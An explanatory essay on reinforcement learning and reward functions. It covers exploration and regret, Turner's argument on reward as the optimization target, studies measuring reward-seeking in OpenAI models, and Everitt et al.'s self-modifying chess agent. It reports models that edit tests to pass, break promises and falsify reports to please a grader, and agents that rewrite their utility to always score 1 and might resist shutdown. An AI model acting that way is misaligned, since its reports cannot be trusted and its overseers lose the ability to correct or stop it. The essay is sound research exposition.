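# Whether Reinforcement Learning Agents Can Revise Their Own Reward Function Through Exploration

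## How a standard agent explores, and where its reward function sits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. A person usually writes the rule that assigns the reward. A robot in a maze might lose one point for every step it spends inside. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for a draw.

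Writing that rule well is hard, and designers often discover a mistake only when they see what the agent has learned to do. The agent explores by taking actions that do not look best now in order to learn from them. A standard agent cannot use exploration to discover that the rule itself is mistaken and then change it. Explaining why requires some terms, which also help identify the part of the standard design that would have to change to make this possible.

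### The parts of the model

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, separates the agent from its environment and lets only three signals pass between them. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent observes a state (the situation it is in) and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. This requirement is called the Markov property, and it limits what a reward can express, as discussed below.

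The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and the reward signal is the series of numbers the agent receives. The implemented reward function is the one actually running, and it may differ from the intended reward, which would express what the designers want.

An agent that cared only about the next number would behave badly in most problems, so it aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the return is

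G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

so a reward that arrives on the k-th step from now counts for γ^(k−1) of its face value. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters. At γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step forever has a return of 10.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on, given how it behaves. Much of the confusion about agents "changing what they want" comes from mixing up value and reward. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment, but it must estimate values from experience and keep correcting the estimates. A typical one-step correction moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. Since the agent picks actions by estimated value, its behaviour can change completely while the reward function stays the same.

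### A maze with two exits

Take a corridor with an exit at each end. The agent starts two steps from the left exit and six steps from the right one, and its only actions are "left" and "right". Leaving by the near exit pays 1, leaving by the far exit pays 3, and every other step pays 0. The discount rate is 0.9. Walking straight to the near exit brings a reward of 1 on the second step, which is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 at the start. Walking straight to the far exit brings 3 on the sixth step, worth 0.9⁵ × 3, or about 1.77. The far exit is nearly twice as good. (This depends on the discount. Below a rate of about 0.76 the near exit wins, and an agent that always went there would be making no mistake.)

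Now suppose the agent is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest estimated value and breaks ties at random. All its estimates start at zero, and for simplicity each new estimate completely replaces the old one. On its first run the agent happens to go left twice, and its estimate for the second step becomes 1. On the second run it happens to go left again, and its estimate for "left" at the start becomes 0.9. Its estimate for "right" at the start is still zero because it has never tried going right there. The agent will therefore go left to the near exit on every later run and never collect the evidence that would correct the zero estimate.

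An agent that sometimes tries the other direction will eventually leave by the far exit, and its estimate for that last step becomes 3. On later passes, the estimates for "right" in the earlier cells also rise, each a tenth lower than the one in the next cell along: 2.7, 2.43, 2.19, 1.97 and finally 1.77 at the start. Since 1.77 is more than the 0.9 for "left", the policy at the start switches to "right". It also switches in the cell beside the near exit, where leaving gives an immediate reward of 1 but turning round is now worth about 1.59.

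The second agent came to choose the far exit because exploration changed its estimates, and through them its policy. The implemented reward function gave a reward of 3 for that exit on the first run, before the agent had been near it, and still does on the last. The greedy agent and the exploring agent have the same reward function throughout and differ only in what they have learned about it.

### How agents explore, and what the methods guarantee

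Researchers often study exploration in the multi-armed bandit, a simplified problem with a single state. The name comes from slot machines. Each of several levers pays out at random around its own average, and the agent tries to find the one with the highest average without wasting too many pulls on the others.

The simplest method is ε-greedy choice. The agent acts greedily most of the time, but with some small probability ε it picks an action at random. Sutton and Barto compared this with a purely greedy agent on 2,000 randomly generated ten-lever problems, with 1,000 pulls in each. The greedy agent found the best lever in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first samples of the best lever were disappointing and it never tried that lever again. It earned about 1 per pull, out of a possible 1.55 or so. With ε = 0.1 the agent usually found the best lever, but it never pulled it more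 than 91% of the time, because it kept choosing at random even when it had nothing left to learn.

Given unlimited time, an ε-greedy agent tries every lever infinitely often, so its estimates converge on the true averages. This guarantee holds only in the limit. In the maze, an agent with ε = 0.1 that currently favours "left" steps right with probability 0.05. In the worst case, its earlier wandering has left it favouring "left" in every cell of the corridor. Walking straight to the far exit then takes six steps right in a row, which has a chance of one in 64 million per attempt. The agent will get there eventually, but it may take a very long time.

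A less haphazard method is optimism under uncertainty, in which the agent treats whatever it has not tried as if it were very good until experience lowers the estimate. One way to do this is to start every estimate too high. Suppose the maze agent starts with 5 everywhere, which is more than the reward at any exit. An untried step keeps its estimate of 5, and the ordinary corrections pass some of that optimism back towards the start. The estimate for "right" at the start never falls below its true value of 1.77, because the agent always replaces an overestimate with a reward plus another overestimate. The estimate for "left" can fall further, and eventually drops below 1.77. So a purely greedy agent, which makes no random moves, ends up at the far exit.

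The trouble with high starting values is that the optimism wears off, and if the payouts change later there is nothing left to prompt a second look. Upper-confidence-bound methods renew it. At pull t the agent chooses the lever a with the largest value of

Q(a) + c·√(ln t / N(a))

where Q(a) is its estimate, N(a) is the number of times it has pulled that lever, and c sets how much it explores. The second term shrinks when the agent pulls the lever and creeps up when it does not. Every lever therefore gets another try in the end, but the poor ones get it less and less often.

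Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, reaches a similar result through random sampling. The agent keeps a probability distribution over how good each lever might be, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the lever with the highest draw. Its chance of pulling a given lever therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that the lever is the best one. A lever it knows little about has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw, which rarely happens with a lever known to be poor.

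Theorists measure such methods by regret, the reward an agent loses by not always playing the best action. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, gave the first proof that the expected regret of Thompson sampling grows only with the logarithm of time. For two levers whose average rewards differ by Δ, the bound over T pulls is of order (ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³, so it grows as the averages get closer. In the simulations of *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), which used three levers over a thousand rounds, the method had settled on the best lever by the end of the great majority of runs. Its regret per round fell towards zero, while the greedy agent's did not. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) also linked Thompson sampling formally to optimistic methods, by showing how to convert regret bounds for upper-confidence-bound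 methods into bounds for Thompson sampling, averaged over the agent's prior beliefs.

Problems with many states are harder, but similar guarantees exist when the states are few enough to list. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) analyses agents that add an exploration bonus to their value estimates. If the bonus is proportional to 1/√n after n visits, total regret over T steps grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per step goes to zero. A bonus proportional to 1/n fades too soon, and the agent can then abandon the best action for good, much like the greedy agent in the corridor, but later.

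When these methods work, they find the best behaviour according to a given reward function. Regret is also calculated from that function's rewards, so a theorem about vanishing regret does not establish whether the function was sensible.

### Why rewriting the reward is not an option

The short argument that an agent can't revise its own reward function is that it can only take actions in its action set, and rewriting the reward function isn't one of them. The maze agent can only go left or right, and no amount of trying those actions will give it one that changes the reward from 1 to 5. A standard agent also doesn't consider, after finishing the maze, whether to pursue a different goal. People often revise reward functions from outside the agent, by training an agent with one and writing another if they dislike the result.

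Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* places the reward function outside the agent's control by definition. In the first edition (1998), they wrote that it "must necessarily be unalterable by the agent", though it may serve as a basis for altering the policy. The second edition's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the general rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. The reward computation is part of the environment because it defines the task, and so must be "beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily".

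The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, regardless of where the hardware is or what the agent knows. A robot's motors and sensors usually count as part of its environment, and so does the circuit that computes its reward, even when that circuit is inside the robot's body. An agent may also know exactly how its rewards come about and still be unable to change them, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

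This argument holds for any agent that fits the model, because the model assumes that the agent cannot change its reward function. But the argument cannot establish that a particular machine fits the model. A real reward function is code on a computer or a person pressing a button, and whether an agent's actions can alter the code or influence the person depends on the machine and its surroundings. If they can, the designer has drawn the boundary in the wrong place and the argument no longer applies. An ordinary action can have this effect even if nobody gave the agent an action for changing the reward.

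### What exploration cannot find out

Suppose the agent can only choose "left" or "right", and the maze's designer mistyped the reward for the far exit as 3 instead of 0.3. Under the intended reward, the far exit is worth about 0.18 at the start, and the agent should use the near one. Could the agent discover the error by exploring?

However well the agent explores, it could not discover that its designer typed 3 by mistake as the reward for the far exit. It learns only from the states it visits, the actions it takes and the rewards it receives. If a second designer had built the same maze and typed 3 on purpose, every policy would produce exactly the same experience in both mazes, so the agent's experience cannot show which designer it has. The agent can learn very precisely that the far exit gives a reward of 3, but its data don't show whether it *should*. To find that out, it would need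 other evidence, such as an instruction, a correction or observations of what the designer does, along with a reason to treat that evidence as bearing on the reward.

Better exploration can even lead an agent further from what its designer wants. The greedy agent, stuck at the near exit, was by luck doing what the careless designer wanted, while the thorough agent found the misprint and built its policy around it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* similarly warns that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces, as well as for winning, may find a way to take pieces at the cost of losing the game. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats the intended task is called reward hacking, and an agent that explores more has more chances to discover a way to do it.

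### What a reward cannot express

Some tasks cannot be captured by any reward function that depends only on the current step, meaning the state, the action and perhaps the state that follows. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) imagines a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward function of this kind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises the reward. One way for Alice to define the task is to list the policies she would accept. The reward function captures the task if the listed policies are all equally good under it and better than every other policy.

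Their most telling example has two states and two actions, A and B. Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state, so she accepts A in the first state and B in the second, or the reverse, but not the same action in both. Her reward function consists of four numbers, A₁, B₁, A₂ and B₂, one for each action in each state. Suppose for simplicity that Bob visits both states equally often whatever he does. The acceptable policies then earn A₁ + B₂ and B₁ + A₂, and the unacceptable ones earn A₁ + A₂ and B₁ + B₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice picks. If she makes both acceptable policies optimal, the other two become optimal as well.

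The same thing happens with a task as simple as "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Whether a step to the left is correct depends on the previous step, but a reward based only on the current cell and move is calculated without that information.

Abel and colleagues drew random tasks of this kind in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no reward function that captured them. Tasks were less likely to have one when their acceptable policies were less alike. The researchers also give an efficient procedure that Alice can use to find a suitable reward function if one exists, and that reports failure if none does. She has to know the environment and the task to run it, so Bob, who sees only the rewards, can't use it.

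Part of the result depends on what counts as a state. If Bob's state on the grid also recorded his last move, Alice could reward him for repeating it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes this point about richer states and also dismisses another of the counterexamples, in which Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches. Few designers would need to express that preference, because both policies lead to identical experience.

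Other goals are harder to express as rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a step-by-step reward can express three families of task: those with several objectives at once, those that call for caution about risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does (always being able to get back to the start, for instance). In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) connect such limits to the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Drawing on earlier proofs, they point out that a reward function can represent a set of preferences only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences treat time.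 One of the classical four, completeness, requires a definite ranking of any two outcomes. Someone who thinks that happiness and justice cannot be weighed on one scale has preferences that violate this axiom, so no reward function will represent them faithfully. The paper recommends that people keep using rewards, but know what they give up by writing a goal down as a reward and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

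This complicates revision, because an agent that somehow learned its reward was wrong, and was free to change the numbers, might still find that no numbers were right. It might need a richer description of the state, or something other than a single number per step. A standard agent can't give itself either of those, just as it can't change the 3 on the far exit.

### Three meanings of "revise"

People who ask whether an agent can revise its reward function may have quite different things in mind, and the answer depends on which.

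They may mean altering it, so that something the agent does changes the rule that is running. In the maze this would take an extra action, such as flipping a switch on the wall that makes the near exit give a reward of 5. The result then depends heavily on whether the agent scores flipping the switch by the old rule or the new one. The same issue arises for self-modification, where an agent changes its own future policy or goals.

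They may mean updating an estimate. In this case, what the designers want determines the correct reward function, and the agent is unsure what that function is. The maze agent might think the 3 is probably right but possibly a mistake for 0.3, and adjust its confidence when the designer winces. The intended reward stays the same. This is ordinary learning about an unknown quantity, and exploration can help if some of the agent's actions bring evidence about what the designers want.

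Or they may mean choosing objectives under a higher-level objective. An agent might set itself the exercise of reaching the middle of the corridor, reward itself for getting there, and drop the exercise once it has mastered it. It would do this because a fixed criterion, such as how fast it is learning or how much it earns in the end, favours doing so. The agent does choose and replace its lower-level reward functions, but the criterion it uses to choose them does not change. The short argument about available actions applies to that criterion just as it applied to the 1 and the 3.

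A trained model can also learn goals that differ from its reward, even if the reward function never changes, but this is different from all of these.

Some exploration methods that work well under a fixed reward can fail when an agent chooses its own objectives. These optimistic methods use a bonus tailored to the reward. Kandemir and Çelikok showed that when goals depend on the data the agent has already gathered, as they do for an agent that sets its own, one of the best of these methods can keep the agent from taking good actions, so that it loses almost as much per episode in later episodes as at the start. If the bonus depends only on how much the agent still has to learn about its surroundings, regret grows at about √T however the goals are chosen. This bonus makes overall regret larger, with no benefit in return when the reward is fixed.

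## Trained models: how exploration shapes learned goals under a fixed reward

In the maze, learning changed a table of estimates. Larger agents are usually neural networks, and learning changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to what it observes. Designers normally use the reward function only during training. The finished model runs without it, and the goals it has learned depend on how the rewards changed the weights. These goals can differ from the reward. Exploration is one reason, because only actions the model tries can earn a reward and change the weights.

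### What a reward does to a model

Training a model with reward need not produce what Turner (2022) calls a "reward optimizer", an agent that would reliably choose the reward if it had to choose between getting the reward and completing the task. Many researchers expected very capable trained models to end up with reward as their goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that this expectation misreads what reward does.

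Turner's argument starts with the example of someone out with friends who thinks that the pizza shop is nearby, takes out a wallet and takes a bite of pizza. The taste releases reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward more likely in similar situations. Because those thoughts were about friends, a shop and food, not reward, thoughts about reward get no stronger. If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and with enough repetition the person might come to eat for the sake of the reward. Turner accepts that this can happen, but sees it as only one of the ways values can form.

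Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts litter in a bin. The rewards strengthen the parts of its network that recognise litter and steer towards the bin. If the robot later learns that the button delivers the reward, it still has no obvious reason to press it. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, but its training has never made it care about that. A robot that aims to clear litter can also predict that it would clear less if it became a button-presser. If it therefore never tries the button, pressing is never reinforced, so a model's choice of what to try can influence its own training.

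Turner's essay first described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 Turner withdrew this as not true in general. Turner now claims only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A 2023 note limits this claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from rewards, without using a model of the world to plan.

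Training selects models that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't favor models that want reward over models that want something that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then wanting reward, the goal or red objects all earns the same reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim in life.

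The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy in the long run don't rebut this argument either, because they assume that the agent tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. A method that satisfied the theorems would carry the drug's high value back, step by step, until the agent set off to get it, much as the 3 at the far exit worked its way back to the start of the maze. But an agent that never tries the drug gets no reward from it that would push it towards the drug.

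### Two robots with the same reward function

Two copies of the litter robot have the same network, trainer and button. The implemented reward function gives 1 when the button goes down, whoever presses it, and 0 otherwise. At first both robots mostly wander. Occasionally one drops litter in the bin and the trainer presses the button. About as often, a robot presses the button by bumping into it.

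By chance, nearly all of the first robot's early rewards come from tidying litter, and nearly all of the second's come from bumping into the button. After a few updates, the first robot tidies in 10% of its attempts and presses the button in 1%, and these rates are reversed for the second robot.

What happens next depends on how fast rewarded behaviour spreads. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for GRPO, a policy-gradient method used on language models. With each batch of attempts, the log-weight of a behaviour (the logarithm of its share before the shares are scaled to add up to 1) changes by

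Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is its average advantage (how far its reward lies above the average, on a normalised scale), and κη is a constant of the training set-up. Tidying and pressing earn the same reward, so they have the same advantage. But the first robot tidies ten times as often, so the log-weight for tidying grows ten times as fast.

The lead therefore widens. If the rule keeps running until the first robot earns a reward in 98% of its attempts, the robot tidies in 97.5% of attempts and presses the button in about 0.5%. It presses half as often as before, even though a press earned the same reward as a piece of litter. For the second robot, the two figures are reversed. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer".

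If both robots are put in a new building with litter on the floor and the button on the wall, and what they learned carries over, the first will head for the litter and the second for the button. They have learned different goals from the same reward function. In the maze, the greedy agent was losing reward by ignoring the far exit, so more exploration could have corrected it. But more exploration gives neither robot a reason to switch, because both behaviours earn almost the same reward. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

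Bad luck can also have a lasting effect. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes the "hot stove effect", in which a learner neglects an option after one bad outcome, as the greedy agent did with the best lever.

Calling these tendencies goals assumes that they carry over to new situations, and how they carry over depends on more than luck. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 different training histories, and tested them in more than 250 environments unlike those in training. They found that salient features drove what the agents generalised to. A large red button might therefore attract a robot more than scraps of paper do, even if both had led to reward equally often.

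Language models have already learned from text and examples before reinforcement learning begins, so their exploration isn't random and some behaviours are common before the first reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that these starting frequencies help predict a model's later behaviour, but that reinforcement learning can change them dramatically. Combining a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward improved the predictions.

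*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar point about motivations, meaning internal features that shape a model's behaviour, without implying that the model has feelings. Two models might give the same correct answer, one because it helps the user and the other because a grader will like it. If a model never answers in order to help the user, the reward function cannot strengthen that motivation.

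### Does an agent have to optimise its reward?

Sutton and Barto's textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Some of Turner's readers therefore objected that an agent which doesn't optimise reward is, by definition, not a reinforcement learning agent.

The definition describes the training algorithm, which adjusts the weights to increase reward. Training produces a model, a network that turns observations into actions, and we can't determine from a definition what that network pursues. The algorithm and the model are easy to confuse because "agent" can mean either. The same algorithm trained both litter robots, but only one of them pursues the button.

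A better objection came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that once a model understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first policy over time. He thought the reward would have to match the task perfectly in practice, which is rare, for incomplete exploration to leave a model with the goal of completing the task. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

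Steve Byrnes replied that reward and task completion may coincide so closely in a model's first training examples that it could learn to pursue either one, or both. A policy that earns slightly more reward later need not prevail, because other features of training, such as regularisation (a penalty that usually favours simpler networks), can favour the policy that earns less. So the disagreement is partly about how often reward and task completion diverge during training, and how early the model can detect the difference.

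Whether an agent aims at reward also depends on its algorithm. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that plans by predicting rewards and picking the plan with the highest total is aiming at reward, and Turner's 2023 note leaves out such agents.

Turner also mentioned two complications that now look important, since both apply to the models that AI companies train today. First, if a model trains on many different tasks, from mazes to sonnets, every task might reinforce thinking about reward, while only one task reinforces each task-specific skill. Second, starting from a language model changes what training can reinforce, in ways Turner had not yet tried to analyse.

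### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

As long as a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin can learn to run to the right instead, and nobody will notice while the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell such models apart by changing what the models believe about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs. To change these beliefs, they wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts that presented a made-up preference as fact, then trained copies of a model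 to predict the text. This training involves no reward, and the documents describe what someone prefers without showing any model acting on it.

Teaching a model only what its grader likes proved ambiguous, because a model that wants to please users may infer that users like the same thing. Each copy therefore learned two opposing claims. One copy might learn that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, while another learned the reverse. The measure compares the two copies:

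Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

Here f is a feature such as single quotation marks, R is the share of answers that show it, and logit R is ln(R / (1 − R)), the log-odds. A positive Δ means the model agrees with the grader. Log-odds allow comparisons between common and rare features, because a raw rate close to 0% or 100% can't change much further.

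To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most tests, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it leaves the method less firmly tested for users than for the other two targets.

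The team then tested four checkpoints, copies saved at successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The team taught each checkpoint contrasting beliefs about what four authorities favored on three matters of coding style. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. In one fake manual, for example, European aviation regulators required for-loops. Covering every pair of authorities in both directions on each matter of style took 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint.

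Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average across 14 coding evaluations, whichever authority was on the other side. When neither authority was the grader, the gap between the two changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on two of the four main evaluations.

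The researchers also tested more serious behavior than the use of quotation marks. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. After learning that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. After learning the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Swapping the beliefs therefore changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training (a Δ of about 0.75 and 4.2, respectively). A second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

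The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had learned any of the documents. The rate changed more in the other condition, in which the model kept its promise because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. If the model behaved honestly in an evaluation while it held that belief, the result would reveal little about how it would behave under a different one.

This counts against the expectation that trained models will mostly disregard reward. In one hand-picked transcript, a user asks for an odd number, the prompt also shows that a grader rewards even ones, and a late checkpoint follows the grader. Turner defined a reward optimizer by this choice, but one transcript isn't enough to show that the model makes it reliably. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means to something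 else, such as avoiding further modification.

The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the rise on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model may only mean that the documents or the training recipe need more work. Still, it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

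### Reward hacking and the spread of strategies

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses a few examples to distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking, which are easy to confuse. A well-known game-playing agent steered a boat in circles to earn points in a way its designers never intended. It was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader, so it can't have been seeking the grader's approval. A language model may find a way to cheat on a coding test, predict that the grader would catch it, and solve the problem properly. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and it may well cheat once it infers that nobody is checking.

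Learning to hack seems to make models more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to both models, using documents that never mentioned editing tests. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

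The effects can reach well beyond coding. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied these wider effects in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Højmark and colleagues report that rewarding models for overt hacking made them misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training, apparently because the models came to pursue the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable, can reduce this misbehaviour, but it does not always work, and undesirable behaviour can still carry over. The hack can earn the same reward with or without this instruction, so what a model learns from a reward seems to depend partly on whether the rewarded action went against its instructions.

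Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait, such as a habit of thinking about graders, more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

The rule from the litter robots roughly explains why. Suppose a model uses a task-specific trick in 1% of its attempts at a task, and works out what the grader rewards in 0.1% of its attempts at any task. Both strategies earn the same reward. If all 100 batches of training come from one task, the trick's log-weight initially grows ten times as fast as the grader strategy's. If each batch comes from a different task with its own trick, each trick gains from only one batch while the grader strategy gains from all 100,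 so the grader strategy's log-weight grows ten times as fast as any one trick's. The two grow equally fast with ten tasks, or with 100 tasks if the model starts out using the grader strategy in only 0.01% of its attempts.

*Physics of RL* presents a more careful toy model with a similar result. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety in training lets it dominate by the end. If its initial frequency is plotted against the variety of training, both on logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. How far this holds for real models depends on whether what a model learns about graders in one task transfers to the rest. The o3 results fit the idea, but they come from a single run and did not vary the range of tasks.

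When exploration shapes a model's learned goals, training changes those goals but not the reward function. The reward function determines which behaviours training reinforces, but it can only score behaviours the model has tried. The robot that learned to press the button did not revise its reward function, which had given a reward of 1 for a press from the start.

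## A chess agent that can rewrite its utility function

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that, unlike the litter robots, can change the rule that scores them, and worked out which ones would.

Their example is a highly capable agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types a move, such as "Knight F3", and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designer expects the agent to apply its intelligence to chess, but the agent works out that a bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

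An agent's utility function scores histories. A history is everything the agent has done and observed so far. The chess agent's initial utility function scores a history by its latest reward alone, so the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent until it types the command. Afterwards, a lost game scores as high as a won one. Whether the agent would type the command depends on which utility function it uses to score the future and whether it foresees how it would play afterwards.

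### Actions that choose the next utility function

In the standard model, an action affects only the environment. Everitt and colleagues give each action two parts:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Here ǎₜ is what the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function it will have from the next step on. If it chooses uₜ₊₁ = uₜ, the agent doesn't change. In another version of the model, the agent picks its next policy directly. The two versions are nearly equivalent, because every policy is optimal for some utility function (for instance, one that gives 1 whenever the latest action is what that policy would have done, and 0 otherwise).

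The model is a deliberate exaggeration in which an agent can make almost any change to itself at any time. If an agent with this much freedom doesn't change its goals, an agent with less freedom won't either.

Here, an agent modifies itself when it replaces the rule that takes everything it has experienced and returns an action. A robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code does this, and so does a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Ordinary learning does not count, because the rule stays the same. The maze agent that switched from "left" to "right" followed a single rule throughout.

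The results also assume modification independence, which has two parts. First, what the agent expects to observe depends only on its past moves and observations, not on changes it has made to its own policy or goals. Second, every utility function scores only moves and observations, so none rewards or punishes a modification as such. In the chess example, the opponent can respond to the agent's moves but can't see or respond to its new utility function. Everitt and colleagues call the first part mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some protection from outside. This part matters a good deal once other agents can read the agent's code.

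### Three agents and one command

Some made-up numbers help show how the agents differ. Suppose each step is one complete game, with a utility of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the discount rate is 0.9. The agent now wins 60% of its games. After the command, it would have no reason to prefer good moves and would win 5%. A steady utility of x per step is worth x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x, so leaving the utility function alone is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6.

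A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then. After the command, every game scores 1, for a total of 10. Since 10 is more than 6, the agent types the command.

An ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function but assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions. It therefore expects to win 60% of its games whether or not it types the command, so it assigns both options a value of 6. Whether it types the command depends on how it breaks ties.

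A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that it would play carelessly after the change. It would still play the current game under the old function, with a 0.6 chance of winning. The later games would add 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. The command is therefore worth about 1.05, and the agent refuses it.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Value of no change | Value of the command |
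|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will really have | 6 | about 1.05 |

If any of the three agents types the command, the designer gets about 1.05 in discounted wins, whatever the agent calculated beforehand. This figure measures performance by the original utility function, as Everitt and colleagues do.

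The table leaves out an agent that foresees its careless play but scores the future by its future utility function. It would know it was about to lose nearly every game and would still value the command at 10, so foresight alone doesn't protect the original goal. Neither does current-utility evaluation alone (judging every future by the utility function held now), since the ignorant agent does that and may still type the command. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent has both.

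### The three theorems

Let u′ be the utility function that gives 1 to every history. By Theorem 14, a policy that chooses u′ at every step has the highest possible hedonistic value, whatever moves it makes. Utilities in the model never exceed 1 per step, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), and this one has exactly that value.

After the change, the agent's moves don't affect its total score, so it may play any chess it likes. It only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent cares only about surviving to keep collecting its score, and it might be hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. The researchers leave open which conditions lead to each case.

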